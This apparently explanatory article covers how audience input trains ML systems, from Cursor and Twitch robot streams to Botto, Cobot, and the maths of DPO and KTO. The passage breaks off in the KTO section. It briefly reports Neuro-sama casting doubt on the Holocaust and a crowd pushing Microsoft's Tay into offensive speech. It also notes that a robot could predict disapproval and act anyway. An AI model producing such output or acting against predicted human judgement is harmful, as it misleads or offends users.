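# Letting outside audiences steer a learning system's training

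## How input from an audience becomes training

Some machine learning systems are trained partly on input from people outside the team that builds them. Passers-by press buttons that teach a light installation what to show. Programmers accept or ignore a code editor's suggestions, and its maker trains the next version on their choices. Chatbot companies collect ratings from users, and a few have asked members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. Here, "audience" means anyone outside the development team whose input can change what a system learns.

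The system acts, and people respond to what they see. Software records their responses, combines them and turns the result into a training signal. Training on that signal changes the system, people respond to the changed system, and the loop repeats. The developer makes choices at every step, such as which responses to record, whose to count and how often to update the system.

### The loop in a working product

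The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action or a reply, such as which line of code to suggest or which image to project. The reward is a number that scores an action or reply, and training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring choices become more likely. Engineers call this kind of trial-and-error training reinforcement learning. A chess program can take its reward from the rules of chess, which define a win. Because no such rules define a good joke or a helpful answer, the developer has to build the reward from people's reactions. Aggregation is the rule that combines many people's reactions into one signal, and it can be as crude as an average.

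Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described how it trains the model behind Tab, a feature that predicts what a programmer will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its suggestion, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on the record of which suggestions users accepted and refused. Cursor then has to release each new version to collect new data, because reactions to the old version's suggestions are a poor guide for judging the new version's. Cursor said that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

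The company reports that a model it trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that users accept its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accept about the same number of suggestions for a given amount of typing (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The improvement is that they see fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps when they are trying to concentrate. The 28% figure alone could give the mistaken impression that the model had become much better at guessing.

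In March 2026 Cursor described using the same method for its coding model, Composer. Cursor says it can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, the reward comes from signs such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, and Cursor tests each candidate before release to catch updates that have made the model worse at something.

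All of this is implicit feedback, meaning a judgement that the developer infers from behaviour. The programmer who presses Tab wants the line of code and is probably not thinking about training. Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a vote. Implicit feedback is more plentiful because it takes no extra effort to give, but it is harder to interpret. A programmer may refuse a suggestion because it was wrong, or because it was right but appeared a second too late.

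Nobody can rate every reply a chatbot might give, so developers commonly train a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's judgements to predict the reward they would give to a reply they have not seen. Preference tuning means changing a language model so that it gives replies people rated well more often than replies they rated badly, with or without a reward model.

### Four channels

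Ratings are only one kind of input. An audience can shape training through four channels:

- Tasks: viewers of a live stream vote on what a program should attempt next, as they did for simulated robots in the project Twitch Plays Robotics.
- Ratings: a chatbot user clicks thumbs-down on an answer that missed the point.
- Examples: someone corrects a clumsy machine translation, and the developer adds the corrected version to the training text.
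- Rules: a developer asks members of the public whether a chatbot should take sides in political arguments, and trains it to follow the answer.

A single rule can affect every conversation the system has, whereas a thumbs-down applies to one reply, and it takes a great many of them to shift a policy. Tasks influence training less obviously, by determining what the system practises. A skill that nobody asks for may never develop, even if the ratings are fair. One interaction can also supply both a task and a rating. When a Cursor user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the open code is the task and the keypress is the rating.

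### The designer and the guide

Before an audience can teach a system, someone has to decide what the system can learn. In *From Performance to Installation*, Perreault, Drouin-Trempe and colleagues (2025) describe how, while working on an artwork, they adapted the Co-Explorer, a program for exploring sounds through reinforcement learning, to control sound and image together. A software agent moves through a space of possible settings while a person rewards or discourages what comes out. The researchers divide the performer's role among a designer, who defines that space; a guide, who reinforces the agent's behaviour; and the machine, which performs. If the designer leaves colour out of the settings, the guide's feedback can't teach the agent anything about colour. The team found by experiment that the space should be neither too large nor too small.

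Guiding the agent to interesting results took several hours, partly because the artists' taste changed. Early on, they rewarded the agent for leading them to surprising forms. After seeing the same patterns repeatedly, they tired of them and began to give negative feedback to settings they had earlier praised. Each judgement was presumably sincere when they made it, but the agent received contradictory signals even though the few people guiding it were experts.

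The team then gave the guide's role to the public. Their installation Trëma, shown at two festivals in Canada, had two round projection screens, each 3.5 metres across, hanging above the street and surrounded by lasers, fog and loudspeakers. Visitors steered the agent with three buttons on a wooden pedestal. The green button rewarded the agent, which then kept exploring similar settings. The red one made it drift gradually towards other settings, and the star sent it to a different region. More than 5,000 people came each night. The artists' impression was that many of them, especially children, pressed the buttons frantically and at random to see what would happen, without realising that an agent was adapting to them. The artists give no count of these presses, but they concluded that the interface did not suit a festival.

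For a later gallery showing, the team invited other artists and replaced the pedestal with a tablet. Each setting had a slider and a switch that let a person take over that setting from the agent. People could now perform directly as well as guide the agent. The team still chose which settings existed.

### What lasts and what does not

Much of an audience's input affects what a system produces without changing the system. A chatbot user who asks for shorter answers may get them for the rest of the conversation, because the model takes the earlier messages into account each time it replies. The request does not change the model, so it has no effect on the answers the next user gets.

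Some products also keep a memory, roughly a file of notes that the software gives the model in later conversations. A user's request for short answers can then stay in effect for months. It ends when someone deletes the note, and it usually affects only that user.

Training changes the model's numerical weights. The change affects everyone who uses the updated version, and deleting the original rating or message later does not undo it. A developer can also make lasting changes to the system's behaviour without training, by filtering its output or rewriting its standing instructions.

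Viewers and users generally cannot tell these cases apart, because they can look alike from the outside. A developer can do so by clearing the conversation and the memory, checking the filters and instructions, and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

### AI live streamers

The difficulty is clearest with AI live streamers, animated characters that use a language model to talk to a live audience. The best known is Neuro-sama, which a programmer who goes by Vedal relaunched as a talking streamer on Twitch in December 2022.

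Viewers clearly shape what Neuro-sama says on air. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed about 20 hours of its streams alongside those of two human streamers who also perform behind animated avatars. They found that 85% of the paid messages to Neuro-sama were questions, commands or suggestions meant to direct the show, whereas over half of those to the human streamers were reactions to something already said. One viewer paid to ask what Neuro-sama remembered about them, and Neuro-sama then spent a segment asking for viewers' birthdays and "remembering" them. In the unpaid chat, questions and commands were the largest category, at 26%. A language model classified both the paid and unpaid messages, but it agreed with a human coder on all 50 paid messages that the team checked.

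Everything in those figures could happen within a single conversation, without any training. Ye and colleagues discuss lasting effects in only one sentence, where they suggest that paid messages may influence future responses, depending on how the platform retains data. They do not test this conjecture.

Many viewers are more certain that audience input trains Neuro-sama, an AI streamer. For *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman (2026) read 1,891 comments from a Neuro-sama fan channel on YouTube. One commenter said that chat and Vedal, the character's creator, had together trained it to be mean, and another attributed its contrariness to training on Reddit and Twitch chat. Hu and Freeman draw on such remarks to describe a closed feedback loop, in which the same audience shapes the system's output and then rewards it. The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is what fans believe.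 Fans can see that the character has changed, but not why. Hu and Freeman list as a limitation that they did not examine how viewers affect AI streamers.

Vedal has said little about how he trains Neuro-sama. In an interview for Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023), he confirmed that it relies on a language model trained on a large amount of internet text, and said that he curates the data it learns on by hand. He would not give more detail because, according to Tubefilter's *There’s an AI VTuber now and it has 70,000 followers on Twitch* (2023), he feared copycats. The curated data might include selected chat messages or none at all. Both articles date from January 2023, and the system has changed a good deal since.

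The same interview describes another way behaviour can change permanently. After Neuro-sama cast doubt on the Holocaust in answer to a viewer's question, Vedal strengthened its filters and told Kotaku that it would no longer talk about the subject. The viewer's question led to a lasting change, but only because the programmer decided to make it. Vedal also takes viewers' suggestions for changes during streams about development. This audience therefore seems to steer the live show and to have some lasting influence through Vedal. Only Vedal can say whether the chat enters training.

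### Volunteers in place of hired annotators

According to Cursor, most language model developers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data. The developer chooses and instructs paid annotators, checks their work, and can stop using those who do it badly. An open audience is much larger, but the developer has less control over it.

The audience members who give input are self-selected. Ye and colleagues collected 550,628 chat messages sent to Neuro-sama over 20.62 hours, or more than seven a second, which is far too many for any streamer to answer. Paid messages, which the platform displays prominently, came at about 41 an hour, from 1.59% of the people who chatted, and only some viewers chat at all. If a developer trained on the messages that visibly steered the show, the system would learn largely from a small and unusually keen group with money to spend.

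An open audience is also mostly unverified. A developer usually sees an account or a button press and has to guess whether the person behind it is a careful adult, a child playing, or somebody with a dozen accounts. Audience members can also talk to each other. Neuro-sama's fans call themselves "The Swarm", after one of its storylines about conquering the world with drones. That joke is harmless, but a group can organise its ratings in the same way. In 2016, a crowd of users quickly pushed Microsoft's chatbot Tay into offensive speech.

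Finally, the audience experiences the system it helps train. An annotator may never use the product, while a Cursor user can see the effects of today's choices within hours. This gives users some reason to respond honestly, although each person contributes only a tiny share of a signal built from hundreds of millions of requests. The system also affects who remains to train it, because viewers who dislike what a character has become can stop watching, leaving the feedback to those who like it.

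## Letting the audience choose tasks and select behaviours

An audience that chooses tasks decides what a system practises, and a standard formula shows how much depends on that choice. Call any task the system might receive c. Let p(c) be the share of training that goes to that task, and R(c) the average reward the policy earns on it. Training then tries to raise

J = Σ p(c) × R(c),

where the sum runs over all the tasks. Whoever picks the tasks sets the p(c) terms, which are the weights.

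A skill that nobody asks for may never develop, because its weight is zero and performing it badly doesn't lower J. Low weights also matter when skills compete. Suppose viewers ask a robot to jump 70% of the time and to walk 30% of the time, and a change to the policy would raise its reward for jumping by 0.2 and lower its reward for walking by 0.3. Training favours this change because J rises by 0.05 (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3), even though it harms walking more than it helps jumping.

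A system that learns one skill sometimes gains a related one without further training. Matthews and Bongard, in *Crowd grounding*, describe earlier experiments in which robots that had learned to obey "stop" also obeyed "halt" without any practice, because the software gave words of similar meaning similar numerical codes. This still depended on someone asking for "stop".

Users of commercial products determine how much training each task gets through their ordinary use, without voting. If few of Cursor's customers use a programming language, for instance, little of the training will involve that language unless the company corrects for the imbalance.

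### Twitch Plays Robotics in 2015

Twitch Plays Robotics let viewers of a live stream choose a robot's tasks. Its format came from the "Twitch Plays" channels, where a crowd plays a video game by typing moves into the chat. *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) describes the first run, which began in October 2015. Viewers saw one simulated robot at a time and could type any command they liked. The software counted the proposals for three minutes, and the most frequent one became the command for the next three. During that time, the stream showed six 30-second trials, and viewers typed whether the robot was obeying.

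Twitch delivers video roughly ten to twenty seconds late, and the lag differs from viewer to viewer. A verdict could therefore arrive after the robot it referred to had left the simulator, and many viewers would have rewarded or punished the wrong movement. To match each verdict to its robot, the team coloured successive robots blue, orange and violet, and asked viewers to type the colour's initial before a "y" or an "n". "By" meant that the blue robot was obeying, and "on" meant that the orange one was not. The software accepted verdicts only on the current trial and the one just before it.

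Over 22 days, 424 people proposed 8,943 commands and gave 7,503 yes-or-no verdicts, which the researchers call reinforcement signals. Of these verdicts, 28% were positive. The team stopped when hardly anyone was still visiting. Only 6,388 of the 57,108 trials, about 11%, received any feedback. Those that did averaged fewer than 1.2 verdicts each, so most of them were judged by only one person.

Viewers issued the command "jump" 385 times, while the second most common command, "walk forward", was issued 58 times. Viewers also proposed many things that no robot of this kind could do, but the five most common commands all named movements. Anetsberger and Bongard suggest that seeing the robots' limits led people towards commands the robots might be able to learn. If so, the weights in the formula depend partly on the system, because people ask for things they have seen it almost do.

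The robots learned nothing during those 22 days. For every trial, the software picked a new random size, speed and timing for each joint's back-and-forth swing, regardless of the command or the verdicts, so a robot given the command "jump" was no more likely to jump than one given "crawl forward".

The learning took place afterwards, offline. The team took the "jump" trials that had received feedback, discarded those that had ended early, and re-ran the remaining 1,712 in the simulator with touch sensors on the robots' bodies. It then trained small neural networks to predict the crowd's verdict from the touch readings. The verdict was the number of yeses minus the number of noes, divided by the total, which gave a score from −1 to 1. Nearly 78% of these trials had received only noes, so a network could have looked accurate by always predicting "no". To prevent this, the researchers gave the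 trials with at least one yes the same total weight as the rest.

On trials held back for testing, the trained networks made smaller errors than networks with random settings. Their errors grew when the researchers shuffled the verdicts among the trials, which is good evidence that viewers were responding to something in the movement rather than typing at random. Robots that spent less time touching the ground tended to get better verdicts, as one would hope for "jump", but Anetsberger and Bongard could not tell whether the networks had found that pattern or a subtler one. The networks amounted to a small reward model for recognising jumps, but the team did not use it to train a robot to jump.

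### The 2017 run and catastrophic forgetting

In the second run the robots did change while people watched. In *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017) report that the stream ran day and night for 31 days from July 2017. In that time 550 users issued 516 different commands and sent 12,247 yes-or-no signals and 4,982 likes and dislikes. The team kept the three-minute votes, the 30-second trials and the colour codes. If nobody proposed a command, the software used "move". That command had more rated trials than any other, so the researchers' default probably accounted for a good part of what the robots practised.

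The population held fifty robots of ten body types, among them a six-legged crab and a ball with a pendulum inside. A small neural network controlled each robot from its sensor readings and a number representing the command. While one robot was on screen, the software picked two others and compared their obedience (yeses minus noes) and popularity (likes minus dislikes). If one scored higher on both without having had more trials, a slightly altered copy of it replaced the other. Over many repetitions, this should spread the bodies and networks that viewers approve of.

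Mahoor and colleagues did not see the robots obey more commands over time, which they attributed mainly to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill during training on a new one. In a single neural network, training for the new task overwrites weights that the old skill relied on. In a population of robots, the skill is lost when the robots that have it are replaced. Good jumpers get yeses while the command is "jump". When the crowd then votes for "stop", the same robots get noes and are replaced by copies of other robots, so the good jumpers may be gone by the next time somebody asks for a jump.

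The formula for J doesn't show this problem because it treats the tasks as a steady mixture. A live vote gives the current command a weight of one and every other command a weight of zero, then switches to another command a few minutes later. A developer who trains on stored data can shuffle the tasks so that old ones keep coming back, but a live audience might not return to them.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the team did not test it by holding the command fixed for some of the robots. Mahoor and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Each command reached the robot as a single random number between −1 and 1, so "run" and "stop" could have nearly the same value, which gave the network very little to tell them apart by. Scarce feedback probably made matters worse. One trial every 30 seconds for 31 days comes to about 89,000 trials, with roughly one yes-or-no signal for every seven trials.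 More than 2,000 robots passed through the population, so each received about six signals on average in its lifetime, possibly spread over several commands, which is little evidence for deciding which robots should survive.

The verdicts were still informative. After the stream ended, the team trained models to predict the crowd's reactions to "move" and "stop" from the robots' sensor data. Eight of the ten body types had enough data, and the models did better on real verdicts than on shuffled ones for seven of them, all but a four-legged robot. The errors were still fairly large, and to get enough examples the team had to assume that a robot that drew noes under "stop" would have drawn yeses under "move". Some of the error may reflect disagreement among viewers. One viewer replied "thats how i run" when another complained that a blue robot under the command "run" was only walking.

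Mahoor and colleagues call a robot safe if it can predict how people will judge an action before taking it. They concede that this is not enough, since a robot could predict disapproval and act anyway.

The team also had to keep people watching. The fifty robots did not produce enough interesting new behaviour, and the researchers reasoned that viewers would be more likely to keep taking part if they kept seeing something new. So they maintained another 200 robots off screen, which evolved, without an audience, to react differently to different commands. Once an hour the software moved one of these into the main population to replace the robot with the fewest trials, and coloured it silver so that viewers would notice it. Training needed many verdicts on the same robots, and this rule protected those with the longest records, but each newcomer had no practice at anything viewers had asked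 for.

In a third run, from May 2019 to March 2020, the software drew each command at random, in proportion to how often viewers had proposed it since the start. This made p(c) equal to each command's share of the proposals, so a command with 5% of the proposals filled about 5% of the trials. Under the earlier voting rule, it might have lost every round to "jump". Viewers now saw two robots at a time and typed the colour of the more obedient one.

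The audience was again far too small for the number of trials. Matthews and Bongard report more than two million robot trials, of which 1.2% received feedback. The typical participant gave six verdicts, and one gave 3,963, about an eighth of the total. Robots from lineages that had survived longer did get slightly better verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.126), so selection had some effect. Most robots judged on many commands were good at only a few, which Matthews and Bongard see as a sign that the tasks interfered with one another. Popular commands kept returning in this run, yet the problem persisted. This suggests that rapid switching was not the only cause of the trouble in 2017, and that small networks and scarce feedback may have mattered as much.

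### Breeding music and pictures by taste

An audience can also shape a system without naming any task, by choosing which of its outputs survive. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, an online experiment that started with a population of short audio loops and let 6,931 people rate them over 2,513 generations. The five-point scale ran from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", according to New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*. The experiment combined and mutated the best-liked loops to produce the next generation and discarded the others.

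The DarwinTunes loops moved towards harmonies and rhythms that listeners to Western pop commonly find pleasing, according to *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, an article on cultural evolution. Their appeal rose early on and then levelled off. The BEACON Center, which studies evolution, gives a likely reason in its account of a commentary by Chris Adami. Clear chords and complex rhythms both made a loop appealing, but mixing the features of two parent loops tended to break up good combinations. If so, the plateau came from how the software bred the loops and is weak evidence about the limits of public taste. Some critics objected that real music develops because musicians change it on purpose, whereas DarwinTunes listeners could choose only among chance variations.

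Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, gave each visitor a separate population to breed, whereas everyone who rated loops in DarwinTunes acted on the same one. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that a visitor saw 15 images, selected the ones they liked, and got 15 new images that the software had bred from the selection. Small networks of mathematical functions drew the images, and these networks could grow more complex with each generation. When visitors were satisfied with an image, they published it, and others could continue breeding from it without changing the original.

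By August 2010, visitors had published over 7,500 images, 88% of which descended from another published image. The average image took about 151 generations of breeding, of which the person who published it did only about 20. Since people usually tire of such programs after 10 to 20 generations, few would have reached 151 alone. After seven years, the site held almost 10,000 images from over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

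In the Living Image Project, which ran from 2006 to 2007, all visitors voted for their favourites from one shared set of pictures, and the software bred a new generation after every 300 votes. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced 25 generations. Secretan and colleagues argue that such a system has trouble arriving at a recognisable picture because voters who want different things cannot coordinate. Picbreeder avoided these conflicts by letting people who disagreed follow different branches. This works for a website that can store any number of pictures, but not for a developer who has to serve everyone with a single policy.

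On Picbreeder, popularity was an unreliable guide to which images were worth keeping. The site counted an image as top-rated if at least three people had rated it and the average was 3.0 or more. Top-rated images had more top-rated offspring than other images did, but most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated. Keeping only the top-rated images would therefore have lost many of the ancestors of later ones. The number of generations behind an image also had almost no correlation with its rating (0.088).

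Open access did not lead to equal influence either. Most visitors only browsed. The ten most prolific users, about 2% of those registered, published more than half of the top-rated images, and one person published over 2,500 pictures.

### Botto

Botto is an art project, designed by the artist Mario Klingemann, in which votes train software that makes pictures for sale. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022) report in *Botto* that over 5,000 people evaluated its images. Voters had to hold the project's cryptocurrency, and those with larger holdings could cast stronger votes. Each voter repeatedly chose between two images, and the project auctioned the winning image every week.

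The conditions for voting seem to have loosened. In April 2023, joining cost at least one token, then about 17 cents, and people with more tokens had a greater say in which image won and in proposed changes to Botto (Fortune, 2023). By January 2025, anyone who visited the website could vote, with or without money in the project, and these votes trained the software, according to Fortune (2025). But Botto's own documentation, as of February 2026, still describes training on the votes of token holders, so it is unclear whether votes from visitors without tokens count in training.

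Botto starts with text prompts that combine random words and phrases. Image models turn these into as many as 70,000 pictures a week, and a "taste model", which estimates how the community will vote, picks 350 of them to show. The votes make the prompt generator more likely to reuse features of prompts that led to popular images, and the taste model trains on the new results. Botto does not retrain the image models, but votes affect how many of the displayed pictures each one supplies. A new model starts with 15% of the pool. Its share then rises or falls with its popularity, and the model drops out if its share stays below 5%. These shares work much like the task weights in the formula, with image models in place of commands.

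Members also vote on a theme, which is closer to setting a task. A language model proposes ten themes, and the software adds the winning one to every prompt for that period. Members can also choose to have no theme. In July 2025 Botto added another process, called "creative reasoning", which runs alongside the original under somewhat different rules.

Voters see only about one in every 200 images in a week when Botto makes 70,000. If the taste model wrongly gives a style low scores, that style is unlikely to reach the voters who could correct the mistake. Botto tries to limit this by including some prompts and images that differ from what it has shown before. Its training rules also limit each voter's influence, so 500 votes for a picture from 500 people carry more weight than 2,000 votes from one person.

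Votes can reflect financial interest as well as taste. At first, the project used its auction income to buy back tokens and withdraw them from circulation in order to make the remaining ones more valuable. Klingemann and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged holders to vote for whatever would fetch a high price. Klingemann told Fortune that voters may feel torn between their own taste and their guess about the market. According to the documentation, sale prices are not currently used in training, but they can still affect it indirectly when people vote with the auction in mind.

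By late 2022 Botto had sold 42 works for a total of about $2.47 million, valued at the time of sale. These sales are weak evidence that voting improved the pictures, because some buyers may have been paying for the story of a machine artist, and Klingemann and colleagues do not compare the winning images with images chosen without votes.

### Guiding the search without defining success

All these systems treat the audience's approval as success, so they have no other standard for rejecting a bad jump or a dull picture that the audience likes. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) propose a way to use an audience's judgement without letting it define success. They note that a reward in reinforcement learning both defines success and leads the learner towards situations worth trying. Their method, Human Guided Exploration, uses people's judgement only to guide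 the search.

The developer sets a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. The robot tries things, and people see pairs of situations it has reached and say which is closer to the goal. From these comparisons the software learns to estimate the distance f(s, g) between a situation s and the goal g. It then picks a situation for the robot to return to, with a probability proportional to

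exp(−α × f(s, g)).

The robot returns to a previous situation and moves randomly to find out what else it can reach. The number α determines how strongly the crowd's input affects where the robot returns. If the estimated distances of two situations are 1 and 3, then with α = 1 the robot returns to the closer one about 7.4 times as often. With α = 0.1, the ratio is only about 1.2.

The policy learns from what the robot did, using a technique called hindsight relabelling. If a robot that was supposed to stack two blocks pushes one into a corner instead, it has still produced a correct example of how to push a block into a corner. The software labels the attempt with its actual outcome and trains the policy to reproduce it. This step doesn't use people's comparisons, so although a mistaken comparison can send the robot to explore the wrong corner of the table, it cannot make the policy count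 a block pushed there as a stacked pair.

Torne and colleagues tested the method with 109 people in 13 countries, who contributed 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen task whenever it suited them. The researchers suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average. The simulated robot learned the task and did better than in a run with 1,670 comparisons from four people, though it is hard to attribute the improvement to the larger crowd alone because the number of comparisons also differed. It also did better than with comparisons generated by a simple program. A real robot learned to pick up and place objects from five initial demonstrations and about 130 comparisons spread over 20 hours of training.

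In simulated tests, adding errors to the comparisons slowed the learning but did not stop the robot from reaching the goal. Every situation the robot has reached keeps some chance of being picked again, so bad advice delays the search without ruling out any route. In a large enough environment, though, a long delay may be no better in practice than failure. Random errors are also a milder test than a group of people working together to mislead the robot.

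The method depends on a goal that the software can check without asking anyone, such as a stack of blocks. Matthews and Bongard began their 2019 stream with two commands, one of which was "being interesting". They chose it because it is unclear how to write a formula for it. For a command like that, people's reactions have to define success as well as guide the search.

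## Learning from ratings

Cobot was an early attempt to train a program on ratings from an open audience when nobody could write a formula for success. In September 1999 it joined LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world laid out like a mansion, and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually had five to twenty users. At first it spoke only when someone addressed it, often to give statistics about who interacted with whom. In May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues began letting it act unprompted and learn from the residents' reactions, as they describe in *Cobot*.

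Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had not yet seen interact. Four actions brought up sports or politics, two of them by quoting a sentence from the Boston Globe. The last two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a phrase and everyone who agrees joins in.

Reinforcement learning also needs a description of the system's situation, or state. For each user, Cobot's software tracked how active that user was, how many of their usual companions were present, which kinds of gesture had been common lately, which room Cobot was in, and whether anyone had recently held a roll call. It also included a number that was always 1 when the user was present, to capture what they liked regardless of circumstances.

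Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" to give Cobot feedback. The software also counted gestures that residents already used with one another, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. It applied all feedback to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken most recently. A user who hugged Cobot for answering a question might therefore have rewarded an unrelated remark about politics.

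The software learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present. Isbell and colleagues expected a few enthusiasts to do much of the training and did not want those people's tastes to govern everyone's experience. Separate policies also made learning faster. Speed mattered because fewer than 700 training examples arrived each month, and users would lose interest if their feedback had no visible effect.

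### What Cobot learned

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 3,171 of them, or one in twenty, received a reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 users. Of these, 218 gave feedback 20 or fewer times, and 15 gave it 50 or more times. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to random. Twenty ratings spread over nine actions is about two per action, too few to reveal anything but a very strong preference. The dedicated trainers had more effect. The policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, and Cobot's behaviour shifted sharply towards roll calls whenever User M was in the room. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice.

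User M liked roll calls in any situation, but other users' preferences depended on the circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated itself. User P followed Cobot to its "home", a room where it was generally alone, and seemed to want different behaviour there. The software could learn these preferences because the state included recent roll calls and the current room, but it had no similar way to represent boredom. Isbell and colleagues had seen many novelties in LambdaMOO go from exciting to irritating, though they found this difficult to quantify.

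Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, but Isbell and colleagues argue that average reward was the wrong measure of learning, partly because tastes change and partly because satisfied users stop giving feedback. Users M and S both rated Cobot less often as the experiment went on, although its behaviour had come to match their preferences. But they are only two people, and they may have tired of training it. A comparison group with an agent that ignored its ratings would have helped to distinguish satisfaction from fatigue.

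Residents could also show displeasure without punishing Cobot. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account, reports complaints about the extra noise in the Living Room. Users could hide Cobot's messages from their own screens or stop it from speaking aloud for a while. In the reward record, someone who did so and never rated Cobot again would have looked much like someone who was content.

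### From pairwise choices to an update

Chatbot developers collect explicit ratings mainly as pairwise choices, in which a person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and as thumbs, which are verdicts on single replies. A common way to turn pairwise choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let x be the user's message, and let A and B be two replies to it with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B). The formula gives the probability that a person prefers A as

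P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of about 0.85 for A gives 70%.

The developer can't observe these rewards, so they train a reward model to estimate them from recorded choices. Write y_w for the reply that the person preferred (the winner) and y_l for the other one (the loser). Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of

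−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This quantity is called the loss, and log means the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser and large when it scores the loser higher.

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. Pairwise choices can therefore show that A is better than B, but not whether either is good. They also can't distinguish an audience whose members disagree from one whose members are each unsure. If 70 people always prefer A and 30 always prefer B, the expected counts are the same as for 100 people who each pick A 70% of the time.

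If the developer tuned a chatbot to raise the estimated reward as far as possible, it could drift towards replies unlike any that people had rated, where the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which also helps to keep replies varied, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the tuned model answers message x with reply y, and let π₀(y|x) be that probability before preference tuning. Training tries to raise

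average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where both averages run over the messages and the tuned model's replies to them. The second average, known as the KL divergence, is zero if tuning has changed nothing and grows as the two models diverge. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

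where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. Tuning multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β makes the differences between these factors larger.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims for the same policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the last formula to give the reward:

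r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is expensive to estimate because it involves every possible reply. It is the same for both replies to a message, however, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. This leaves a loss that depends only on the language model before and after tuning:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x))).

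Each recorded choice raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, most strongly when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods in tests on summarisation, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

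### How tuning can turn 70% into 99.9%

Suppose 100 people compare replies A and B, and 70 prefer A. Suppose also that the untuned model gives A and B equally often and never gives any other reply. The best-fitting reward for A is then higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), and putting this difference into the formula for the best policy gives

odds of A to B = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β).

At β = 1 the odds are 2.33 to 1, so A makes up 70% of the tuned model's replies, matching its share of the raters. At β = 0.5 the share is about 84%, and at β = 0.1 it is over 99.9%. The same calculation for other majorities gives the following shares:

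| Raters who prefer A | A's share of replies at β = 1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

Low values of β are common. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task. With β at 0.1, the 30 people who preferred B would get it in about one of every 4,800 replies.

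Sometimes this amplification is desirable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should not repeat it in half of its answers. If A is correct and B is a common mistake, a tuned model should almost always give A, even though 30 raters chose B. But if A is a formal greeting and B a friendly one, the 30 raters have a reasonable preference that the model will almost never satisfy. The counts are the same in both cases, so the developer needs other information to tell them apart.

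These shares describe the theoretical optimum. Actual training may stop short of it, and a real chatbot can give far more than two replies. The shares also depend on how often the untuned model gave each reply. If it gave B four times as often as A, tuning with β = 1 would bring A to only 37% despite its 70% support, whereas β = 0.1 would bring it above 99.9%. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *KTO* that the best DPO policy can favour the minority's reply if the untuned model favours it strongly enough. A strong penalty therefore preserves variety, but it can also preserve behaviour that most raters dislike.

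### Training on single thumbs

DPO needs a choice between two replies to the same message, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) to train on such ratings. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and are typically more sensitive to losses.

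KTO has no losing reply to use for comparison, so it uses the average change in the model's behaviour as its reference point. Let

d(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

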